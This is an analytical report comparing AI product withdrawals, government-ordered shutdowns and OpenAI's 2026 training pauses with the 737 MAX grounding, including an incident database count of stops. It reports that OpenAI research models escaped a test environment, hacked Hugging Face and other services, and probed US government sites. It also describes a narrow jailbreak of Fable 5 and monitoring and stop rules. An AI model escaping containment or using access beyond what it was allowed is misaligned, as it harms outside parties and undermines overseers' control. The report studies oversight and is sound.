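In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the model-hosting website Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from running in research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It examined each job before letting it resume.

Soon afterwards, OpenAI also stopped some training. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, it said that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. Smaller runs continued, partly to collect evidence about how the models behaved.

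OpenAI's two reasons were the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for dangerous capabilities. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached that level. A model at this level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

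*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at that point. The company had therefore written down a condition for stopping in advance, which neither Microsoft with Bing Chat nor Google with Gemini appears to have done. Such a rule makes it harder to argue for continuing once the condition is met. But OpenAI wrote the rule, decided whether Astra met its condition, and announced in the same August post that it would revise the framework.

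A further pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. This time OpenAI stopped both training and evaluation of its most capable models. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to "hit pause" again in future (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Training restarted without internet access.

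These pauses resemble a halt to test flights more than a grounding. ChatGPT and OpenAI's other released products stayed available, and Forlini reported in August that work on customer products was continuing. By contrast, the FAA's order against the 737 MAX stopped passenger flights but not engineering tests.

For OpenAI, though, the harm had occurred during development. A test flight mainly endangers its crew and the people beneath it, but OpenAI's models had attacked other companies' systems during testing. Taking ChatGPT offline would have done little about that danger, although an aviation authority would still have wanted to know whether the released models also tended to attack other systems.

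The pauses also led to standing rules for stopping a training run. Under the August rules, OpenAI's monitoring system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of finding worrying behaviour. If staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the run. By November the company could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of someone ordering it, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

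OpenAI has compared its own work with aviation. On 28 September, during the second pause and three days before resuming training, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to document safety before continuing any advanced training run. Ideally, they would do this with a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risks are acceptable. OpenAI called this a goal to build towards and acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard.

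### Were the newer decisions better documented?

OpenAI's second post on GPT-4o explains the failure better than anything Microsoft, Meta or Google published about the four earlier cases. OpenAI explained which tests had missed the fault and admitted that it had discounted its own testers, whereas Peter Lee never said what Microsoft's "critical oversight" with Tay had been. Willison (2025) called OpenAI's first post "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good post-mortem, the report engineers write after a service fails.

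Even so, the post contains no measurements. OpenAI did not publish the A/B results or say how often GPT-4o flattered users before the update, after it and after the rollback. This makes the fix hard for outsiders to check, as was the case with Bing Chat and Gemini, where the companies described improvements without giving evidence of them.

xAI gave an exact starting time and a specific cause for Grok's behaviour, and it published the new system prompt on GitHub, a site for sharing code. This was a real gain in openness, since anyone could now read the instructions that xAI meant Grok to follow. But the fault had come from other code that slipped in old instructions, and a published prompt would not reveal that happening again.

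Meta explained the least, as it had with Galactica. PPC Land's *Meta drops Instagram tagging tool, preps Muse Image for advertisers* pointed out that Meta did not say how many images people had made with the Instagram function or how many accounts they had used. Meta also removed the description of the function from its launch post, so readers can no longer learn there how it worked or that it was on by default.

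OpenAI wrote at length about its new safeguards in 2026 but was slower to explain the incidents that prompted them. Forlini noted that when OpenAI announced the August pause, it had still not told the public what it had asked its models to do before they attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI promised to publish a technical report in the following weeks.

The September pause was confusing at the time. Condon reported that the decision came on 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. The company later said the pause had started on 20 September. In late October, Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that the company attributed the pause to the research model's internet access. Training had by then been running again for three weeks.

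Outside experts examined OpenAI's systems, which had not happened publicly with Tay, Galactica, Bing Chat or Gemini. METR and Redwood Research, which study AI risks, announced on 22 October that they had found several new vulnerabilities inside the company, according to *OpenAI：在加强安全措施且断开互联网连接的情况下，恢复了前沿AI训练*, a report on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. A grounded aircraft type ordinarily could not return to service until such findings had been dealt with, but OpenAI had already resumed training when the two groups announced theirs.

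## Has a government ever forced an AI model offline?

Governments have forced AI products offline several times, at first only within their own borders. An Italian order led OpenAI to close ChatGPT to users in Italy for about four weeks in 2023, and Indonesia and Malaysia blocked xAI's chatbot Grok in January 2026. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent a letter to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and within hours Anthropic switched off its two most capable models for every customer worldwide. The public version stayed off for 19 days.

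### Italy and ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, issued an emergency order against OpenAI under Article 58(2)(f) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). That article of the EU's privacy law lets a national authority limit or ban the processing of personal data. The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

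The Garante was concerned about much more than the leaked titles. The law firm Clifford Chance (2023) described a two-page order that listed several likely breaches of the GDPR. OpenAI did not tell people how it used their data and had no adequate legal basis for training on it. ChatGPT's answers were sometimes wrong, which matters in privacy law when they concern real people. The company also had no working check on users' ages.

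The Garante restricted the use of personal data from Italy rather than ordering OpenAI to take ChatGPT down, but the effect was much the same because a chatbot cannot answer people without processing what they type. OpenAI's Sam Altman said the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government and stopped offering ChatGPT there, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review* (2023).

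The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set the conditions for return 12 days after the order. OpenAI had until 30 April to meet seven of them. It had to explain publicly how it used personal data for training, and show that explanation to users in Italy. It had to let people object to this use and have false statements about themselves corrected, or erased if correction was technically impossible. It could no longer cite its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data. It also had to turn away users in Italy who gave an age under 18. Two other measures could wait until after the service was back: a media campaign to inform Italians, due by 15 May, and a plan for proper age verification, due by 31 May.

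OpenAI reopened ChatGPT in Italy on 28 April, 29 days after the order. *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators’ privacy demands* (Chan, 2023) lists a new page about training data, an objection form and an age check among the changes.

This was closer to a grounding than anything Microsoft, Meta or Google did in the four earlier cases. A public authority used a legal power, published what the company had to do and kept the right to step in again. But most of the conditions required only notices and forms, and none required OpenAI to show that ChatGPT made fewer false statements about people.

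The Garante also had more trouble enforcing the measures due after the service returned. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for failing to carry out the media campaign. A Rome court annulled the fine in March 2026 because Ireland's regulator had become responsible for OpenAI in February 2024, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026). The court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law.

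### Two countries block Grok

In January 2026 people were using Grok to turn photographs of real women and children into sexualised images. Malaysia's communications regulator sent notices about this to X and xAI on 3 and 8 January. The regulator found the companies' replies insufficient because they relied mainly on users reporting abuse, according to Michigan Public's *Malaysia, Indonesia become first to block Musk's Grok over AI deepfakes* (2026).

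Indonesia became the first country to block access to Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia followed the next day. Digital Policy Alert's *Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission issued temporary access restriction against Grok* (2026) records that the Malaysian regulator had based its notices on Section 233 of the Communications and Multimedia Act. Both governments blocked the whole chatbot, though they had complained only about images. A government cannot easily block a single function of a service from outside, so a capability pause usually needs the company's cooperation.

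xAI had already restricted image generation and editing to paying users in the week before the blocks. On 14 January it said that no user, paying or not, could now get Grok's account on X to edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing. It also said it would stop people from generating such pictures in countries where they are illegal, DW reported. The restriction may not have worked at first. The Washington Times (2026) noted the next day that, according to multiple reports, users could still edit images in this way. The European Union, Britain, India and France were also scrutinising Grok by then, so it is hard to say how much the two blocks contributed to xAI's decision.

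Malaysia restored access to Grok on 23 January, after X confirmed that the required safeguards were in place, according to the regulator's statement (Bernama, 2026). Indonesia followed on 1 February, after the company promised in a letter to strengthen technical safeguards and limit some features. Alexander Sabar, the official in charge, called the letter "a basis for evaluation, not the end of supervision" and said Indonesia could reimpose the ban (ANTARA News, *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions*). Both countries let Grok back largely on the company's assurances and planned to check afterwards, whereas the FAA tested the 737 MAX before it carried passengers again.

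### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mythos 5 was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its cyber defence programme. Fable 5 was for the general public and had stronger safeguards. It passed certain requests about hacking, biology or chemistry to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026).

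A week earlier, President Donald Trump had signed an executive order creating a voluntary system for the government to examine powerful models before release. Relations between his administration and Anthropic were already poor. Earlier in the year, the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Defense Department had labelled it a "supply-chain risk".

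At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who told the company it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that evening and announced it in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*.

### What triggered the order

Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get Fable 5 to do some cybersecurity work that its safeguards should have blocked. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with the White House, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

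Anthropic thought the finding far too small to justify the order. It called the weakness a "narrow potential jailbreak", meaning a method that gets past a model's safeguards for one kind of task. The company regards universal jailbreaks as much more serious because they would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities, and it said no tester had found one for Fable 5. Anthropic argued that if every narrow jailbreak led to a recall, no company could release a new model.

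Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same software flaws, and that every model tested could match Fable 5's most serious result. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had similarly argued in an open letter to Lutnick that comparable abilities already existed elsewhere.

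Lutnick's letter gave a different reason for the order, which was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get to use the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. Bloomberg also saw the letter but reported that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions (*Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, News Times, 2026). The two reports are compatible if he named a danger without offering evidence for it.

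Another concern may explain why the order also covered Mythos 5. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), US officials worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. This concern fits the order's stated reason better than Amazon's finding does, since Amazon had studied the safeguards on Fable 5.

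Nobody had reported harm from either model, so the order was preventive. A grounding of the 737 MAX would also have been preventive if the FAA had acted on its forecast of 15 crashes. Stopping a product to prevent harm is defensible, and arguably better than waiting for an attack. But the FAA had calculated the risk, while the Commerce Department published neither a risk estimate nor a test result.

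### Who decided

Lutnick signed the letter, but he was probably not the first official to want Fable 5 off the market. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that the administration had asked Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily and that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, had resisted. If that report is right, the government first sought a voluntary withdrawal, like Microsoft's withdrawal of Tay, and compelled Anthropic to act only after that request failed.

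The two sides disagree about what happened before the letter. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the administration thought Anthropic had failed to respond seriously to Amazon's concerns. David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, said the company had refused to fix the weakness. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

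Sacks's account and Anthropic's can both be true, because Anthropic may have declined to fix a weakness that it considered trivial and knew about only from conversation. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, wrote that they cannot both be true (Krikorian, in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*). He is right, though, that nothing on the public record settles the matter.

On 18 June, four members of Congress wrote to Lutnick about the order (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked when the government had first raised its concerns with the developer, whether it had offered a chance to fix the problem before issuing the order, and who in the administration would decide whether the public could use the model again.

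### What legal force the letter had

The letter was binding, and Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic disobeyed. It was an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department tells a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to US firms that sell chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and it doesn't publish them, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The public learned the wording of the Anthropic letter because reporters obtained copies. The FAA's order against the 737 MAX, by contrast, was a public document.

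No US law dealt specifically with withdrawing a dangerous AI model, so the Commerce Department used export law. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal bases. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

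Both bases apply only if there is an export, and the claim that there was one was the weakest part of the government's case. Anthropic's customers send requests over the internet to computers that run the model and get answers back, but they do not receive a copy of the model. The Commerce Department had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely in this way is not an export, and those opinions were still on its website in June 2026. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which would be unnecessary if the department already had that power.

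It was also doubtful whether a model counts as "technology" under the act. The law defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter named no such item. Earlier rules had covered a model's weights, which someone can copy and transfer, but not the model as a service.

The lawyers found the worldwide scope unprecedented too. The military intelligence regulation covers particular countries, but Lutnick required a licence for Canadians and Britons as well as for Russian officers. The four members of Congress asked whether the department had followed the consultation and public notice process that the act requires before the department controls an emerging technology.

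Mayer Brown did think the public record gave the government a factual basis for finding a risk from foreign military intelligence, given what the models could reportedly do. A court might therefore have accepted that the risk was real and still ruled that export law was the wrong way to address it.

Legion LegalTech, a US company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order. The company had built its platform on Fable 5 and employed developers in Canada. It argued that no export classification covers a model hosted in the cloud, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. It also argued that Anthropic had acted only under threat of enforcement.

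Legion dropped the case once access returned, so no court ruled on the order. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process" (Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*). The controls lasted 18 days, and an order that short will usually end before a judge can review it. The order's legality therefore remains in doubt, and the department could use the same theory again.

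### What exactly stopped

Lutnick did not order a general shutdown. Under the order, an American could have kept using Fable 5 without a licence, as long as no foreign national had access. But the order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it saw no way to comply except to switch off both models for everyone.

The letter had more reach than the FAA's grounding order, which had left decisions about most of the 737 MAX fleet to other countries. Anthropic controlled access to its models everywhere, so a US official's letter to the company cut off access for users in every country at the same time.

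The order also affected work inside Anthropic because it covered the company's own foreign employees, even those in the United States. The FAA, by contrast, had left Boeing's engineers free to work on the grounded aircraft. But everyone could still use Anthropic's older models, including Opus 4.8, to which Fable 5 had been redirecting risky requests.

With more notice, Anthropic might have kept Mythos 5 running for at least some partners. Only a few organisations had it, and checking their staff would have been far easier than checking the general public. The government approved a similar arrangement two weeks later.

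### What Anthropic had to show before the models returned

The letter of 12 June explained how to apply for a licence and said that the requirement would last until further notice, but it set no conditions for lifting the restrictions. Anthropic's technical staff then met officials almost every day.

On 26 June, Lutnick wrote again. He had determined that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for some users, and he released Mythos 5 to a list of more than 100 US companies and agencies. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could use it too. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time, and Fable 5 stayed offline.

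The version with fewer safeguards came back first because the government could name every organisation on the Mythos list but could not know who would use Fable 5. Anthropic had originally restricted Mythos for the same reason.

The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users around the world on 1 July. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Lutnick's final letter cited three undertakings by Anthropic:

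- to look for security risks and deal with them
- to cooperate with the government on protocols for these models and future ones
- to report malicious activity

He added that the department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, and said it blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. As a result, Fable 5 would refuse more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The 99 percent figure is Anthropic's own, and it measures resistance to one known technique, so it is a poor guide to how well the classifier would block new ones.

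The Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also examined both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic wrote that the centre's researchers agreed they were "extraordinarily strong", but gave no figures from their tests. If the researchers thought that of the old safeguards too, the department's experts rated them more highly than the order implied.

None of the reported terms dealt directly with diversion to foreign military intelligence. Fable 5 became available again to foreign nationals everywhere, and Anthropic announced no nationality check. Better safeguards were relevant to the stated danger, since they make the model less useful to a foreign spy. Still, the terms suggest that officials cared most about the safeguards and earlier access to Anthropic's future models, and that the military intelligence rationale mainly served to bring the case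 under export law.

Besides a repair, Anthropic promised the government early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It also promised to work towards a voluntary industry standard, and began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scale rates a jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic says Amazon's finding would score very low on the first of these. If such a scale had existed in June, the two sides would at least have had a common measure of severity.

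### Was the shutdown justified?

Few of the critics thought the models harmless. In one of the sharpest attacks on the order, Krikorian wrote that the danger was real and that he was inclined to believe people who had seen the government's briefings. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe models through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. Two days before the order, Amodei had called for mandatory testing by outside experts. Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta, blamed the episode on Amodei's warnings and wrote that "one reaps what one sows", though a company can warn that a technology is dangerous without accepting every measure taken against it.

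The better criticism is of how the government acted. Krikorian pointed out that there was no published threshold, written technical finding, way to contest the order or independent review. Ten days earlier, the administration had chosen a voluntary system and said it had no plan for mandatory licences. The FAA also grounded the 737 MAX before it had set conditions for return, so the order was not wrong simply because it was hasty. But the FAA stated its evidence, and existing law set out how Boeing and the airlines could challenge the decision.

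Krikorian also doubted that the shutdown reduced the danger, because other models were catching up. He cited a test by Britain's AI Security Institute in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated cyberattack in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview, an earlier version of Mythos, in three. Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models, and the test did not include Mythos 5, which Anthropic described as better at this work than any other model. Krikorian's argument is therefore stronger for Fable 5, whose safeguards blocked most such work, than for Mythos 5.

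The shutdown also took a tool away from people who repair software. Krikorian had a direct interest in the outcome because his colleagues at Mozilla had used Mythos Preview to find 271 bugs in Firefox, which they fixed in a single release. Foreign defenders had to wait longest for access. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) pointed out that the ban had included cyber defenders from America's international partners, and that every organisation approved on 26 June was American. Anthropic was still negotiating access for its foreign Glasswing partners when Fable 5 came back.

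Commerce Department spokesman Benno Kass defended the speed of the talks, saying the department had protected American security and leadership in AI in just two weeks. That speed caused alarm abroad. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch" and urged the EU to develop its own AI. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, wrote that a nation dependent on others' technology can be "unplugged overnight".

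On 26 June, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. It did so at the government's request, without waiting for a letter of its own. Altman said this was not "quite the process that we think is optimal".

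## How fast did each withdrawal come?

The Commerce Department ordered restrictions on Fable 5 three days after Anthropic released it, and the FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days after the crash in Ethiopia. The two intervals match only because the first starts at a product's release and the second at a crash. Airlines had been flying passengers on the MAX for about 22 months when the FAA grounded it.

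When AI companies withdrew a product or paused a capability on their own authority, they did so between 16 hours and three weeks after launch. That is quick, but these times are a poor guide to how promptly companies responded to warnings. They also don't measure how often companies withdraw faulty products, because the comparison excludes products that stayed online.

### Four intervals

The action is the moment when a company or government began a withdrawal, pause, restriction or rollback. Deleting individual posts, as Microsoft did with Tay, does not count, because the product itself went on working as before. Four intervals start or end at that moment:

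- Launch to action starts when the public could first use the product, or the faulty version of it. It is the longest time for which the fault can have affected the public.
- Warning to action starts with the earliest known sign of the fault that the decision-maker could have seen, whether or not anyone there did see it.
- Outcry to action starts when complaints spread in public or, for the 737 MAX, with the second crash.
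- Action to return ends when the public can use the product or function again.

| Case | Launch to action | Warning to action | Outcry to action | Action to return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX, US grounding | about 22 months | 135 days | 3 days | 616 days |
| Tay, withdrawal | about 16 hours | about 10 hours | under 10 hours | 6 days to a brief accidental restart, never relaunched |
| Galactica demo, withdrawal | about 2 days | over 2 days | about 41 hours | never returned |
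| Bing Chat, restriction | 10 days | 86 days | unknown, under 10 days | 4 days to first loosening |
| ChatGPT in Italy, ordered withdrawal | 120 days | 10 days | unknown | 29 days |
| Gemini's images of people, capability pause | 21 days | unknown | up to 3 days | 188 days for subscribers, about a year for free users |
| GPT-4o update, rollback | 3 days | over 3 days | under 3 days | service never stopped |
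| Grok's replies on X, capability pause | about 16 hours | unknown | under 16 hours | unknown |
| Grok in Indonesia, block | unknown | unknown | unknown | 22 days |
| Grok in Malaysia, block | unknown | at least 8 days | unknown | 12 days |
| Fable 5, ordered withdrawal | 3 days | unknown | no outcry | 19 days |
| Meta's Instagram images, function removed | 77 hours | unknown | under 77 hours | no return announced |

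The warning for Tay was the 4chan thread about the bot, which anyone at Microsoft could have read. Before launch, Meta had a warning from Galactica's test results, and OpenAI had one from testers who thought GPT-4o felt slightly off. The table omits OpenAI's 2026 training pauses because the company had not yet released the models.

Governments let the AI products they had stopped return after 12 to 29 days. Companies that withdrew products on their own often took far longer to bring them back, and some never did. This probably has more to do with the products than with who made the decision. ChatGPT, Grok and Fable 5 were central to their makers' business, so the companies had a strong reason to satisfy the authorities quickly. Tay and the Galactica demo were experiments, and Google could sell Gemini without pictures of people.

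### How the starting point changes the result

Microsoft limited Bing Chat ten days after opening the preview, but 86 days after a user complained about the chatbot on Microsoft's support forum. Counting from the complaint treats a forum post as a warning to the people in charge. A stricter measure would start when managers learned of the problem, but that date is unknown.

The range is even wider for the 737 MAX. The FAA grounded it:

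- 135 days after the first crash
- 129 days after receiving the flight recorder data
- 100 days after its own staff forecast 15 more crashes
- 3 days after the second crash
- a few hours after Boeing showed officials the two overlaid flight paths

All of these figures are correct, so critics and defenders of the agency can each choose one that suits their case. The 100-day figure is probably the fairest measure of the FAA's performance. The agency had already calculated the danger itself when that count began, so the figure does not depend on hindsight about what a single accident meant.

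Hindsight can distort any count that starts with a warning. After a well-known failure, people look for earlier signs and usually find some, while similar complaints about products that never failed go unnoticed. Reporters found the forum post because Bing Chat was already in the news. Nobody seems to have searched as hard for early complaints about Gemini's images, so the gap in the table is not evidence that Google acted faster than Microsoft.

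Counting from launch has a different weakness, because some faults take longer to appear. Users found Tay's faults within hours because they were trying to. The MAX's software became dangerous only when a sensor failed, and the first crash came about 17 months after the aircraft entered service. Microsoft withdrew Tay 16 hours after launch, but the FAA could not have acted that quickly on the MAX, however alert it was.

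A decision also takes time to carry out. Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down, according to an Axios headline cited in *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how authorities halt dangerous machines and software. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o took about 24 hours.

The delays after public outcry vary the least. Where the date is known at least roughly, companies acted within about three days, as did the FAA after the second crash. Bad publicity may well be what makes organisations act, but the table is weak evidence for this because it leaves out companies that ignored an outcry.

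### How many people a short delay can affect

The number of people who meet a fault depends on how heavily they use the product as well as on how long it stays online:

exposure = rate of use × delay

By eWeek's count, Tay posted more than 96,000 tweets in the 16 hours before it stopped tweeting, or about 6,000 an hour. If the rate was steady, Tay sent some 60,000 of them in the ten hours after the 4chan thread began. If Microsoft had stopped the bot one hour into the thread, it would have prevented about 54,000 tweets, though many of those were harmless.

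About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT when OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o. OpenAI gave no daily figure, but each weekly user must have used ChatGPT on at least one day, so the daily average was at least 500 million divided by 7, or about 71 million people. OpenAI began rolling the version back three days after completing the release, so the exposure was at least 214 million visits, counting each person once a day.

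The real number was probably higher because many people use ChatGPT every day, although use may have been lighter over the weekend that fell within the delay. Even if each visit produced only one answer, ChatGPT would have matched Tay's entire output in about two minutes. The comparison is rough because a ChatGPT answer usually has one reader and a tweet can have many.

Exposure alone does not measure harm. The number of bad answers is the exposure multiplied by the share of answers that show the fault, and OpenAI has not published that share for GPT-4o.

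The severity of each failure matters too. If all 387 MAX aircraft had kept flying for the three days after the second crash, they would have accumulated about 3.2 aircraft-years of service. The FAA had forecast roughly one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years, which puts the chance of another crash in those three days at about 1 in 3,000. The forecast was probably too low, but even that chance is serious when a crash can kill more than 150 people. ChatGPT's three days of flattery reached far more people but did most of them little damage.

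A developer can reduce exposure by limiting the number of users instead of withdrawing an update sooner. If OpenAI had released the update to 1 percent of users for the first three days, the exposure would have been about 2 million visits on the same assumptions. But a small release helps only if someone spots the fault before the wider release. OpenAI had tried the update on a small group first, and those users liked it.

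### BlenderBot 3, which Meta left running

On Friday 5 August 2022, Meta opened a US public demo of BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot that could search the internet. *‘It is painful to see some of these offensive responses’* (Meyer, 2022) reports that the chatbot was soon repeating antisemitic tropes and denying that Donald Trump had lost the 2020 election. Microsoft had withdrawn Tay over similar material, but Meta kept BlenderBot 3 online.

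Joelle Pineau defended that decision on 8 August in a note added to the launch post, Meta's *BlenderBot 3* (2022). Pineau, who later explained the closure of Galactica, argued that public demos were important for building robust chatbots and reported that Meta had already collected 70,000 conversations to improve this one. A quarter of participants had given feedback, covering 260,000 of the bot's messages. They flagged 0.11 percent of those messages (about 290) as inappropriate, 1.36 percent as nonsensical and 1 percent as off-topic.

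Meta gave a failure rate, which Microsoft did not do for Tay or Bing Chat. The figure is limited because most participants gave no feedback and it counts rude remarks and antisemitic ones alike. Users also had to be over 18 and agree not to provoke the bot into offensive statements, so the rate may be lower than it would have been with unrestricted public access. Even this low rate would produce about 79,000 inappropriate answers daily in a product giving 71 million answers a day, the minimum for ChatGPT in April 2025.

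Meyer thought Meta's position was fair because the company was trying to make the bot safer and had not fully rolled it out. He also noted how much attitudes had changed since Tay, with companies now treating offensive replies as material for training.

Yet three months later Meta closed the Galactica demo after about two days. Meta's promises probably mattered more than the quality of the models. It required BlenderBot 3's users to acknowledge that the demo was for research and entertainment and that the bot could make untrue or offensive statements, whereas it had advertised Galactica as a tool for scientific work. Galactica was not obviously the worse model. BlenderBot 3 was built on OPT-175B, which had done worse than Galactica on tests of truthfulness and toxic language, but Meta had trained BlenderBot 3 further, so OPT's scores are only a rough guide to it.

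### Why these cases cannot give a rate

Suppose 100 chatbots develop a serious fault, and their makers withdraw ten after three days and leave the other 90 running. Someone who studied only those ten would find that every company had acted after three days. They would find the same if the makers had withdrawn all 100 after three days. Working out how often companies withdraw faulty products requires counting the products that stayed online as well.

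The same selection makes companies look faster than they are, because an average of recorded delays leaves out products that were never withdrawn. Statisticians call these cases censored, since the wait is still growing and has no final length. When Pineau defended BlenderBot 3, the wait had already reached three days, about as long as Meta's Instagram function was available in total.

A list drawn from press coverage favours famous products and spectacular faults, because a company that quietly switches off a little-used function may never make the news.

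### What the incident databases count

Incident databases partly remedy this problem because they include products that nobody stopped. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near-harms, has entries for Tay and BlenderBot 3.

Perez used it for the most detailed count so far. He had two language models from rival companies independently classify 1,400 incidents by what, if anything, had stopped the AI system, and settled their disagreements by rules he had fixed in advance. After removing incidents in which AI was incidental, he had 1,213 left. Nothing stopped the system in 972 of them, or 80 percent. The other 241 divide as follows:

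- 76 stops by private decision, such as a developer withdrawing a product
- 58 orders from government agencies
- 41 court orders
- 34 cut-offs by a platform or cloud provider
- 32 automatic stops inside the system itself

Private decisions therefore ended about 6 percent of the incidents. This figure only approximates a withdrawal rate, because it includes decisions such as Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests after a car killed a pedestrian in 2018. Perez also did not count withdrawals that came after the harm was complete. When a security robot ran into a small child at a shopping mall in 2016, the mall took its robots out of service within days, but he classified the incident as having no stop.

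The two models' classifications of what had stopped the system matched in about 80 percent of incidents, so individual classifications are uncertain. The overall finding is more reliable, because settling the doubtful cases the other way would raise the share of incidents with no stop to about 86 percent.

A second public database, AIAAIC, gives a similar figure. *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,060 of its incidents. In 47 of them, or 4.4 percent, someone discontinued a product, feature or dataset permanently or for a long time. The paper's examples include Tay. Another 121 incidents fall into a category that combines product recalls with the removal of individual pieces of content.

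A language model did the classification, and it matched human judgments of the actions 87 percent of the time. With a 13 percent error rate, the count for a category as small as 4.4 percent could be well off, so the 47 discontinuations are best read as "few". The contrast with other responses is too large to be an error of that kind. The party responsible for the harm made a public statement in 541 incidents, more than eleven times as many as ended in discontinuation. BlenderBot 3, which Meta defended and kept running, is in this respect more typical than Tay.

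Two other studies do not separate withdrawals from other measures:

- *RealHarm* (2025), a collection of failures by language-model applications, finds that damage to the deploying organisation's reputation was the main business harm in almost 90 percent of incidents. About a fifth of those had severe consequences, which frequently included taking the system offline. If every severe case had ended that way, the share would be about 18 percent of all incidents.
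- Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What Works?*, drew on 9,705 news articles about AI incidents, but put withdrawals in the same category as limits on features and promises not to use AI for certain tasks.

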